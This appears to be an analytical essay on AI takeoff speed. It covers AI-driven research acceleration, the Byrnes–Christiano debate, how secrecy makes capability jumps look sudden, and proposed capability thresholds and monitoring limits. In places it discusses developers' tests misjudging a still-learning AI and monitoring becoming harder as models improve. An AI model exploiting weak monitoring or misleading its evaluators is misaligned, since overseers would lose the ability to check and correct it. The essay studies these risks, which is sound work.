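OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. Its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the industry since late 2024, which is 14 points a year. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as good as a full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as valuable.

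Google DeepMind's figures are harder to interpret. When it released Gemini Argon, it published a chart, much like OpenAI's, of how often its AI completes tasks of different lengths. But the chart covers only one period, as Naam notes, so it can't show whether the pace has changed.

Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, this doesn't prove *r* is above 1. If AI suddenly doubles the amount of research a company does, progress speeds up at first whatever *r* is. If *r* is below 1, progress then slows again unless AI keeps taking over more of the work. A better test would be whether the pace kept rising after AI had taken over nearly all of the work, and no company has reached that point. METR didn't see any bottleneck at Anthropic, including a shortage of compute for experiments, that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks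 changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident about this conclusion.

### Would takeoff be gradual or sudden?

Steven Byrnes thinks takeoff would be sudden even without a feedback loop. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that a still-undiscovered brain-like method would take between zero and two years to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence. At the low end, a single training run might go from one to the other within a week.

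He explains the difference with a rough formula from Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI will make research effort rise even faster. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would have very low recalcitrance, which is why he expects a small team to need little labour and compute. Self-improvement might shorten the last part of the process. By then, he argues, the AI would already be good at almost everything else, so the most dangerous transition would be over.

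Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects developers to build weaker AIs first and use up the easy gains on them. Developers can copy an AI, make it larger or run it faster. As Byrnes describes Christiano's view, they would do all of this before the AI reached human level, to compensate for its weaknesses, so these advantages would not be left to cause a sudden leap at the end.

Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff would require a bottleneck that let early versions do impressive work but held back superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. For language models, the obvious candidates are chips, data and the large experiments needed to find out what works. Byrnes thinks these are specific to language models and wouldn't hold back a system that learned like a brain. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether there is a powerful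 method that needs fewer chips, less data and smaller experiments.

The record since 2021 favours Christiano on language models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it could complete tasks that take a programmer about 4 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for later models as 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was only twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, and the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Millions of people also used weak language models for years before any model could do original research.

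Christiano's economic prediction has had less support. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19% a year, and nothing close to that has happened. If AI went far beyond human ability in the next year or two, his economic prediction could fail for lack of time, even if he was right that the technology would improve gradually.

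The same record is little evidence for or against Byrnes's prediction, because nobody has yet found the brain-like method he has in mind. He would expect language models to improve steadily until something else overtook them. His view would look much less plausible if a brain-like AI appeared, became commercially useful and then spent five years below human level.

Gradual improvement can also have sudden effects. If a problem takes an expert 200 hours, a model with a horizon of 27 hours will usually fail at it. Three more doublings would raise the horizon to 216 hours, which would take less than 11 months at METR's rate. To someone who watched only that problem, AI would seem to go from useless to competent almost at once. General models' progress from the unit distance problem in May 2026 to the Riemann hypothesis in November may have looked sudden for a similar reason.

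### How secrecy makes progress look sudden

A model also seems to appear suddenly if its developer has kept it secret. If ability doubles every *d* months and a developer hides its progress for *m* months, outsiders eventually see a jump of

2^(*m*/*d*)

With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the jump grows quickly:

| Time hidden | Apparent jump in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
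| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

The developer's own staff would have seen the same progress happen gradually. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, the jump after a year of secrecy would be about 8 or 13 times instead of 10. A model with a time horizon ten times as long could easily have abilities that nobody outside had prepared for, though the longer horizon doesn't make it ten times as intelligent or as dangerous.

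Secrecy can also hide a change of pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Anthropic had previously estimated its acceleration at 1.7 times, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR included newer, unreleased models. If a hidden project progressed twice as fast as METR's trend, six months of secrecy would hide a tenfold jump.

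In a statement reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that outsiders find it hard to tell how fast AI is improving because most research happens inside the leading companies. Anthropic still removed most of METR's best evidence, partly because it might help other developers go faster. Disclosing the causes of a speed-up could therefore make takeoff faster, while disclosing its size would mostly give people more warning.

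These calculations apply to general models. METR's tasks can't measure a system that only predicts how materials behave. If such a system were secret, outsiders might first learn of it from a surprisingly good battery or a new weapon.

### Four kinds of takeoff

The table compares the main possibilities. In it, "narrow" means a science-only system that doesn't work on AI research. A STEM AI that does AI research would be closer to the general cases.

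| | Likely speed | Warning time | Who would hold the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow and open** | Years or decades | Years | Companies that can test and manufacture its inventions |
| **Narrow and secret** | Similar or slower | Years for the economy, perhaps none for a weapon | The owner, but only in some technologies |
| **General and open** | Months to years | Months | The few companies with the most compute |
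| **General and secret** | Similar with current methods, zero to two years with Byrnes's | Weeks, or none | The hidden project, or anyone who steals its model |

Narrow systems would make takeoff slower because their discoveries have to pass through laboratories and factories before they change much. An open project would publish results and sell products along the way, so governments and competitors could anticipate its effects. A secret project could skip publishing and selling if its goal were a single weapon, but it couldn't transform an economy in secret.

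For general models, openness has mixed effects on speed. Published methods help every developer, and revenue from customers pays for more chips. A secret project would lack that revenue, though it could still read everyone else's published research. With current methods, it would probably be no faster than an open project, and inspectors might notice its data centres.

Byrnes's method would remove most of these limits. The project would need so little compute that it would have no reason to sell an early version to pay for more compute. Its engineers could also improve the AI so quickly that preparing the current version for customers would seem a waste of time. Byrnes therefore doubts that anyone would release such an AI before it became superintelligent, and even the developers might still be testing it at that point. Those tests could mislead them, because an AI that keeps learning might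 fail a test and work out the answer a few days later.

He sees one way for people to slow this down, which is for a single group with a large lead to keep its method secret and spend that lead on careful testing. He thinks that would gain months at best. Secrecy would slow takeoff only if the group behaved responsibly and nobody else found the method in the meantime.

### What a secret project would do to agreed limits

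OpenAI's November 2026 proposal would require developers to prove their safeguards before each agreed step up in capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. At the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because monitoring has become harder as models have become more capable.

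Such limits could make takeoff more gradual by splitting one long acceleration into steps with checks between them. They could also help a cautious company that would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

A secret project would undermine both benefits, because it could continue while the companies that had agreed to the limits waited at a threshold. At METR's rate, a rival that kept working through a six-week pause would increase its time horizon by a third, and one that worked through a six-month pause would multiply it by 3.2. A company that even suspected such a project would have a reason to keep its own pauses short.

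The proposed measure, perplexity, wouldn't settle these suspicions. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because the company calculated them with internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at research.

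Anthropic already has a threshold based on speed. Once AI lets it make two years of progress in one year, it plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more thoroughly. In August 2026 it reported that it hadn't reached this point. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has now passed it. A threshold like this would suit a general model that speeds up its own development, but a science-only system could invent something very dangerous without making AI research any faster. Developers would need a separate limit for such a system, based on what it could design.
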